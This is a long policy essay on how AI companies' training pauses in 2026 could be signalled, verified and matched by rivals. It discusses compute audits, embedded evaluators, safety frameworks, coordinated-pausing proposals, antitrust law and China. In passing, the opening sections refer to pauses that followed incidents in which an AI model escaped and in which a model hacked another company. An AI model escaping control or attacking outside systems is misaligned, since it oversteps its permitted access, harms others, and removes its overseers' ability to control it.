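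Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions". He also said the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Predictability matters for signalling as well as safety. If OpenAI had said in June that it would pause for two weeks whenever a model escaped, its rivals could have checked in August whether it kept its word.

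Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the August pause. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because a company has to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By her test, a two-week pause could be sincere and sufficient. But a rival applying that test would need to know what the standard was and whether the company had met it, which is much harder to find out than how long the pause lasted.

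The pauses that followed incidents probably deserve less weight as signals, even if they were entirely sincere. If 90% of reciprocators and 80% of racers would stop some training after one of their models had hacked another company, a rival that initially saw a 50% chance that the developer was a reciprocator should raise its estimate only to 53% after such a pause. If half of reciprocators and a fifth of racers would delay a run without an incident, a delay would raise the estimate to 71%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a rival could learn more from Anthropic's November delay than from the other three pauses put together, provided that Anthropic's account of it is true.

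The main reason to doubt that account is that Anthropic may have been between training runs anyway. Nobody outside the company has shown that it had the data, code and computers ready to start pretraining in November. RogerDearnaley argued that the delay should not be judged by itself, because the company was moving researchers and tightening security at the same time. This suggests that Anthropic was serious in general, but it does not settle whether the company delayed a run it could have started, since a natural gap in the schedule would also be an ideal time to move researchers.

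AI companies often delay models for reasons unrelated to restraint. In 2025 Meta reportedly postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because it had not improved enough, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly held back a model after having trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Neither company cited safety. If safety pauses come to earn good press or a higher share price, the next company with a disappointing model may be tempted to call its delay a safety pause. Outsiders would then find it even harder to recognise a sincere one.

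Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He also objects to the "Race to the Top". In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and this pushes other companies to race too. A rival that agreed with him would give more weight to Anthropic's place at the frontier than to six weeks without pretraining.

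RogerDearnaley thinks that Anthropic's behaviour makes sense for a company that would slow down if everyone did, but not alone. For example, a company might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping and letting the competitor win would then be a mistake. If the chance is 90% when everyone slows down, and 70% when neither company stops because each is equally likely to win, the payoffs are those of an assurance game. By the formula given earlier, the company should hold back if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will.

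If OpenAI's leaders have the same view with the names reversed, both companies will keep racing until one finds good enough evidence about the other. This can happen without either being reckless, as long as each believes it is the more careful of the two.

As of 5 December, Anthropic had not extended its delay or said that it had met its new standard. Its decision, due in January, should be more informative than the announcement was, because a gap between training runs would probably end on schedule. If Anthropic delayed training for several more weeks because its security was still not good enough, while OpenAI and Google carried on, it would be much harder to suspect that the delay was only such a gap.

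## Whether a rival can see that training has stopped

Anthropic's competitors have little evidence besides its word that it has stopped pretraining. Seismometers in other countries could detect a nuclear test, but a training run takes place in a data center whose computers would be busy even without it.

### What a rival would need to know

To believe that a developer has paused pretraining, a rival needs to know that the run has not begun, that the developer has not moved the chips to equivalent work, and that nobody is training the same model at another site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. In its scheme, a developer declares how it uses its AI chips, and a verifier checks that the declared work happened as described and broke no rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden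 data centres.

A developer that wants to cheat will train where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret runs in known data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, it would use a hidden one, and the chance of catching it would be 30%.

The main doubt about Anthropic's November delay is whether the company had a run ready to start, and even perfect checks of this kind would not settle it. Someone would have to read the company's schedules and talk to its engineers.

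### Why a partial pause is harder to check

If a company stopped all development and all service to customers, any large job on its chips would break the pause. In a partial pause, the chips stay on and the verifier has to tell permitted work from forbidden work, which is difficult because the same chips can do either. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at tasks, which is much the same computation as answering customers. A small experiment may be safety research, a test of an idea for the next model, or both.

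In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers whose conversations it then uses for training. If this company stopped pretraining and moved those chips to reinforcement learning, neither its electricity bill nor the 64% share would change much.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a boundary that companies could not evade by describing their work differently. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models. Their own definition makes exceptions for such work but, in doubtful cases, errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities work. A company that wanted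 rivals to believe its pause could likewise stop some harmless work, so that outsiders had fewer borderline cases to judge.

### Power, satellites and chip records

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, and infrared images can help find one that looks like something else, but neither can show what the chips are computing. Measurements of power use may distinguish developing a model from running a finished one, but they are too coarse to identify a particular kind of development. Baker and colleagues therefore treat imagery and power measurements as supplements to stronger methods. They add that a developer could hide a data centre underground or under water, but would then need specialist builders, who might reveal it.

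Chip records could help rule out a hidden site. A verifier would track random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction and inspect them to confirm where they were and who owned them. The many chips that companies have already bought would be hard to trace. The records also wouldn't catch a company that rented computers, since every chip would be where it was supposed to be. Outside computing power is one of the loopholes that most worry Larsen and Dean.

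### Checking the computation itself

Some AI chips have security features that allow only approved system software to run. In principle, such a chip could also sign a record of its work (attestation) to show which code and data produced a model. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced suitable features, according to Baker and colleagues, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and a hardware flaw may be impossible to fix without replacing the chip.

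A verifier could instead attach separate devices. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. The verifier could also pick random segments of a declared training run, repeat them on computers it trusts and compare the results, which would help to show that the declared run took place. To show that no other run did, the verifier would have to compare the total declared work with the total estimated from the sensor readings.

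Larsen and Dean propose a system that relies more on bookkeeping. A company would log every job, recording who started it and the chip-hours, code and data it used. It might publish a summary every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. They accept that the basic version would not stop a determined cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

An error of 6% may be acceptable for enforcing a cap on capabilities research, which is what they have in mind, but it could be far too large for proving that a single training run has not begun. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. If auditors could overlook 6% of that work for six weeks, the company could hide about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish,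 said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer. The company could therefore hide a whole frontier training run within the auditors' margin of error.

### What staff could reveal

A secret run on that scale would still need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the staff who build and maintain data centres. Interviews and whistleblowing need little new technology, so governments and companies could use them sooner than attestation or network taps. It is less clear how well they would work, because a company might confine the secret to a small, loyal group. That will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

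In the proposed whistleblowing scheme, employees would privately read the parts of their company's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who read that no pretraining would start before January would know if this was false. Employees would also meet the verifier in person at regular intervals, so the company could not easily tell who had reported a problem. Financial rewards might encourage reports, and paying only for those the verifier could confirm would discourage invented ones.

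AI researchers have already criticised their employers in public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote a post accusing both companies of racing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Several current Anthropic employees supported the post. A company with staff like these would take a considerable risk by faking a pause. But it could move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making any false statement for its staff to report.

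The table shows how far each method had developed. Most of the assessments come from Baker and colleagues, who were writing in July 2025.

| Method | What it could establish | What it could miss | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | That a large data centre exists | What its chips are doing, and well-hidden sites | In use for other purposes |
| **Power measurements** | Roughly whether chips are developing or running models | A switch from one kind of training to another | Available, but coarse |
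| **Chip records** | Where large numbers of chips are | Rented computers, and chips sold before the records began | Proposal |
| **Attestation by chips** | Which code and data produced a model | Work on chips with broken security | Limited versions exist, none of them robust |
| **Network taps and sensors** | That known chips did no large undeclared job | Small jobs within the margin of error | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
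| **Audited logs of computing power** | How a company divides its chips between uses | Mislabelled work and outside computers | Proposal from November 2026 |
| **Interviews and whistleblowing** | Whether staff know of a secret run | A secret that few people share | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| **National intelligence** | Possibly any of these things | Unknown | In use, and needs no consent |

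### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could combine several kinds of evidence, since they can read internal records and question the people who made them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, including to its training processes. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared it to the way government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

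METR's staff had begun work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay. Over eleven weeks they did the work of two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. By October six of its employees had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They were measuring how much AI had sped up the company's research, but similar access could show whether a training run was ready and whether anyone had started it.

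Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Other companies have promised less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving anyone a permanent place inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Testing a model for a few weeks shows how it behaves, but not what the company is doing with its other chips.

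A rival also has to decide whether to trust an evaluator that the pausing company chose. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison to banking overstates how strong a check the arrangement provides.

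METR has shown some independence in what it publishes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have published that. Still, disagreeing about a threshold is easier than accusing the company hosting it of faking a pause, which METR has not had to do.

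OpenAI has let METR study its models, so it has less reason than a Chinese company to distrust METR. Officials in Beijing could hardly rely on a small American nonprofit to vouch for an American company. An evaluator that both sides had agreed on in advance, or a team from third countries, would be more credible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire such people to conduct interviews. But a six-week pause might be over before the two sides had agreed on the evaluators.

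### Progress that needs fewer chips

Methods that track chips work best if important advances need a great many chips. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

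Kaplan's article replied to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model by that measure, but it scored 137 to o3's 149.

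So a rival could have proof that a company had done no pretraining and still face a much better model at the end of the pause. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A pretraining pause may have the same effect if the company does not pause its other training.

McCandlish's figure alarmed some people who had hoped to enforce agreements by monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) feared that unmonitored computers might soon be enough to train a dangerous model, or might be already. That seems too pessimistic for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 chips more than nine months at the speed assumed above. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect thousands of chips working for several months. Someone replying to the post also noted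 that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since McCandlish was describing only most of the company's models.

The worry grows as algorithms improve. If a better method cut the computation required by four fifths, the same 10,000 chips could finish training in about two months. Developers can look for such methods during a pause, using experiments too small for the proposed monitoring to detect.

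However, small experiments can miss improvements that give large gains only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. A company doing only small runs could easily overlook it. A long halt to large runs should therefore slow research on algorithms too. But Davidson expects the overall effect on AI-driven research to be small, and six weeks is a short wait for the next large run.

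### Secrets and partial evidence

The records that would best prove a pause are also among those that companies most want to protect. Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as computing power and training information. Nolan reported in September that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

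METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence. Competitors could read those conclusions but not check them. The deletions should not make competitors much more suspicious, because an honest company and a dishonest one would both have secrets to protect. But they make a competitor's confidence depend almost entirely on how much it trusts METR.

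Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a developer's confidential records while revealing less of them. The verifier would supply and secure a small cluster of computers, and the developer would control what information left it. The verifier could then test the records on the cluster and take away only a short result, such as whether the developer had kept to the rules. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unsolved problems.

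Companies sometimes decide that openness is worth the loss of secrecy. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November, he accepted that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind. This is a clear case of one company reciprocating another's move, although they exchanged information rather than restraint. The figures are of limited use for checking a pause because each company reports its own results and measures them on its own code. oaoage notes that outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels.

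Anthropic's figures may even have weakened its signal. They include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower pretraining loss than earlier ones and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. This adds to the suspicion that Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run when it announced the delay, although it could have pretrained that model some time before.

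Incomplete evidence can still change a rival's decision. Suppose that 50 of 100 reciprocators and 20 of 100 racers really delay a run, the same proportions as in the earlier example, and another 30 racers announce a delay but train in secret. Without checks, half of the 100 announcements come from reciprocators, which matches their share of all developers, so the rival learns nothing from an announcement. If inspectors expose 20 of the 30 fakes and accuse nobody wrongly, the rival's estimate that a pausing developer is a reciprocator rises to 63%. If they expose 25, it reaches the 67% threshold at which restraint becomes worthwhile. Exposing all 30 would raise it only to 71%, because 20 racers really paused.

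## Promises to match a pause, competition law and government policy

A rival that has good evidence of a pause still has to choose how to respond. Some developers have said in advance what they would do, which could help another company decide whether to risk pausing first. But developers can revise most of these statements at will. Two American companies that promised each other they would pause might also break competition law.

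### What developers have said they would do

Anthropic has come closest to promising to match a pause. In June 2026 it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, this would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI's partial pause in August fell far short of these conditions, so Anthropic did not have to match it to keep its word.

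Two companies could both make this promise and keep it while racing each other indefinitely, because each would be waiting for the other to stop. For the promise to lead to a pause, they would have to arrange to stop at the same time, or one would have to stop first.

Each company also has a safety framework, a published policy on the safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous. The frameworks discuss rivals, but mainly rivals that are less careful:

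- **Anthropic** promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.
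- **OpenAI** said in its April 2025 framework, which it began rewriting in August 2026, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.
- **Google DeepMind** said in its February 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

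A racer could learn from these policies that pressing ahead might lead its rivals to relax their safeguards, but a reciprocator would learn almost nothing about what it would get in return for a pause. Anthropic's narrower commitment also lapses if a competitor takes the lead. Anthropic was ahead on Epoch AI's index when it announced its November delay, so the delay is better evidence of how it behaves as a leader than of how it would respond to a rival's pause.

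One older promise applies regardless of what rivals do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a rival cannot easily predict when any of them would stop. Amodei made a similar promise in November, writing that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot check what a company believes.

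Chief executives have sometimes responded to each other faster than their written policies would suggest. On 12 September, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman was promising to match a rival, but only in admitting evaluators, not in stopping training. He then said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing is not stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. The voluntary pause he had discussed with his staff might therefore have been well short of a full halt.

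Rivals would probably doubt some executives' promises more than others. In June, before Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who predicted that Musk "would never slow down".

### Whether a revisable promise ties anyone's hands

A promise binds a developer only if breaking it would do the developer more harm than keeping it. If the developer can rewrite the promise first, it faces only the harm from rewriting. Suppose a company would gain 3 units by resuming training early, lose 5 units in staff and reputation by breaking its word, and lose 1 unit by announcing a new policy first. It would keep the promise if it couldn't change it, but because it can, it rewrites the policy, resumes training and comes out 2 units ahead.

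Dropping its 2023 promise does not seem to have harmed Anthropic severely. Scientific American reports that by June 2026 the company had raised money at a valuation of close to $1 trillion and confidentially filed to go public. This is weak evidence of the promise's effect on staff, who may have cared more about it than investors did. Some investors may even have preferred a company that would not stop alone.

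A promise can still influence a company that is free to revise it. In August, OpenAI carried out the pause its framework called for, even though it was about to rewrite the framework. Such a policy therefore gives a rival fair evidence of what a company will do in the next few weeks, but poor evidence of what it will do once the promise becomes hard to keep.

A notice period would make the promise stronger. The 1963 test ban treaty lets a country withdraw only after three months' notice. A developer could similarly offer to match any verified pause of up to six weeks and promise 90 days' notice before withdrawing the offer. A rival could then begin a pause knowing that the developer couldn't withdraw the offer partway through without openly breaking its word.

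### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for pauses that spread from one developer to the others by an agreed procedure. They set it out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), and it has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
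4. The developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Participation could be voluntary and enforced only by public pressure. Developers could instead make a formal agreement or sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, or a law could require them to take part. Under any version that worked, Anthropic and Google would have heard about OpenAI's August pause when it began rather than after it ended.

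A developer that promises to match its rivals' pauses would stop much more often. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given quarter, a developer that stops only for its own failures will pause in 10% of quarters, while one that stops for anyone's failure will pause in 41%. In exchange, a developer that reports a failure doesn't fall behind the others, so it has less reason to hide one. But a company that is already behind would gain from failing a test, since its failure would also stop the leader.

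A developer that joins the scheme and accepts these extra stops shows rivals some willingness to reciprocate. Its pauses after that show mainly that it is following the rules, much as OpenAI's August pause did.

### Waiting periods and capability limits

Two proposals published on 30 November 2026 would impose restraint on all the leading companies at once. Amodei wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules to pace frontier development as a whole. The law would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next. OpenAI proposes agreed limits on capability, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards are adequate.

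The proposed 60-day wait and the proposed capability limit would affect a leading company differently. Suppose one company is ten weeks ahead of its rival. If both have to wait 60 days after each new model, the leader stays roughly ten weeks ahead. A capability limit stops the leader first. If the leader needs 12 weeks to show that its safeguards are adequate, the rival reaches the limit two weeks before the leader can continue. The rival may also be able to copy the leader's safety work and meet the requirement faster.

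Anthropic had the leading model in November and proposed the wait, while OpenAI was behind and proposed the limit. Each company may think its own idea is safer, but each also asked for restraint that would suit its position.

OpenAI had already asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Under a legal requirement, developers would not need to trust a rival's promise. But complying would not signal restraint, because developers who wanted to race would have to comply too.

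### When matching a pause breaks the law

Until Congress passes such a law, competition law limits what American companies can promise each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without asking why the companies made them.

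Whether a pause is legal therefore depends heavily on how a rival comes to match it. Here are four situations involving two developers, A and B:

| Situation | Example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent action** | A pauses for its own reasons | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Parallel conduct** | B sees A's pause and decides alone to pause too | Low by itself, but higher if A and B have been discussing it |
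| **Agreement to restrict output** | A and B promise each other to stop until March | High, even if both sincerely want safety |
| **Invitation to collude** | A announces that it will stop if B does | Uncertain, even if B never replies |

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement between competitors plausible. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, since competitors often reach the same decision separately. A company that wants to match a pause is therefore probably safest if it decides alone and records its own reasons.

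An invitation is harder to judge, because a separate law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against it even if the rival does not accept. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. On a public call with investors, the company had described how it would raise its prices and what it would do if its main competitor did not cooperate. A public offer to pause if rivals do has the same conditional form, but its purpose is safety and it does not mention prices, so the FTC might well treat it differently.

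A developer can reduce the risk by pausing regardless of what its rivals do, and by asking the government to extend the pause to everyone. Under Osgood's GRIT, the sender also acts without waiting for a promise, but it invites a response. The more precisely a company describes the response it wants, the more its announcement looks like an offer.

A formal agreement carries the most risk under competition law. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection, would also help prove that an agreement exists. A joint pause with a shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

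Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside the industry. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh that chance against years of litigation and damages worth three times the proven loss.

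### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which will give customers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

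The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, which the plaintiffs use as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

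Lehane's statement makes this more than a case about parallel conduct. But companies can discuss tests and security without agreeing to restrict output, and the September endorsements were vague. None of the other companies publicly matched Anthropic's delay in November, which also makes it less plausible that the companies had already agreed to slow down.

Even a weak antitrust case could discourage companies from signaling. A chief executive who wants to reassure a competitor has to say publicly what the company will do and why, and plaintiffs can quote those words in court. Legal risk also makes silence harder to interpret, because a reciprocator may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, and a racer that would have kept quiet anyway can give the same reason. But legal risk is only a partial excuse, since either company could still pause independently.

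### The dispute over an exemption

OpenAI asked Congress in September whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. Earlier in the year, some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the subscribers who sued that September could still say that Congress had enacted no exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

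The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

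This suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the leaders' profits and let them control when smaller companies may catch up. But a company that sincerely intended to match a pause would also want legal protection, so asking for an exemption is weak evidence either way.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law, and warned that accepting safety as a justification for less competition could lead to accepting many other social and economic goals as justifications too.

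The Justice Department can partly reassure a company with a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not prevent private lawsuits. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He and Felstead may disagree less than they seem to, because Miller discusses safety work in general, such as shared tests, while Felstead focuses on a joint pause, the form of cooperation most likely to cause legal trouble.

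In July 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC were still revising their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI in mid-November. An American waiver would not settle the legal question in Europe, where the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition makes AI less risky, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

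### Mixed messages from Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence officially backed outside evaluators, but it did not settle whether companies may agree to pause. Informal encouragement from officials would not settle that question either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it.

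President Trump has given companies little idea of what to expect. Huamani reports that in September he rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", but within days said he was forming an AI task force. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

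This uncertainty affects how a company responds to a rival's pause. A company that expects a law to slow everyone down within months risks little by stopping early, but one that expects no law may fall behind if it stops, with no guarantee that others will ever have to.

### What China has said

After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

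Chinese officials had spoken about restraint before. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition in AI and compared it to driving fast without working brakes. Such statements don't commit China to anything, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to slow down. But they would make it somewhat easier for Chinese officials to justify responding to an American pause.

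Chinese developers have made safety promises too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on testing, security and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitment Zhipu signed in Seoul went further because it covered stopping development. None of these promises commits a company to match an American pause, and a Chinese developer would probably want its government's approval before promising to do so.

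### Whether a pause would help China

On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the usual objection to a pause. He said the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Curi and colleagues). Anthropic made a milder version of the argument in June, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

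The objection is weak against a single short pause. If the US lead is seven months, a complete six-week standstill would leave about five and a half, even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. The objection is stronger against a rule that applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about four of those seven months. In both cases, the US would probably lose less of its lead than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy during a slowdown.

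Bessent also assumes that China is a racer, which a pause might help to test. But if losing to China would be as bad as he says, the trust threshold is very high, so even a fairly small chance of being wrong would make him refuse. Chinese officials who feel the same way about losing to the United States would refuse too. Both governments might then keep racing even if each would prefer that both stopped.

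Amodei accepts much of Bessent's objection. He wants to coordinate with China but keep export controls, which would protect the American lead, so he is asking China to slow down when it is behind and short of chips. A Chinese government that cares most about catching up might welcome an American pause on those terms but not think it worth matching.
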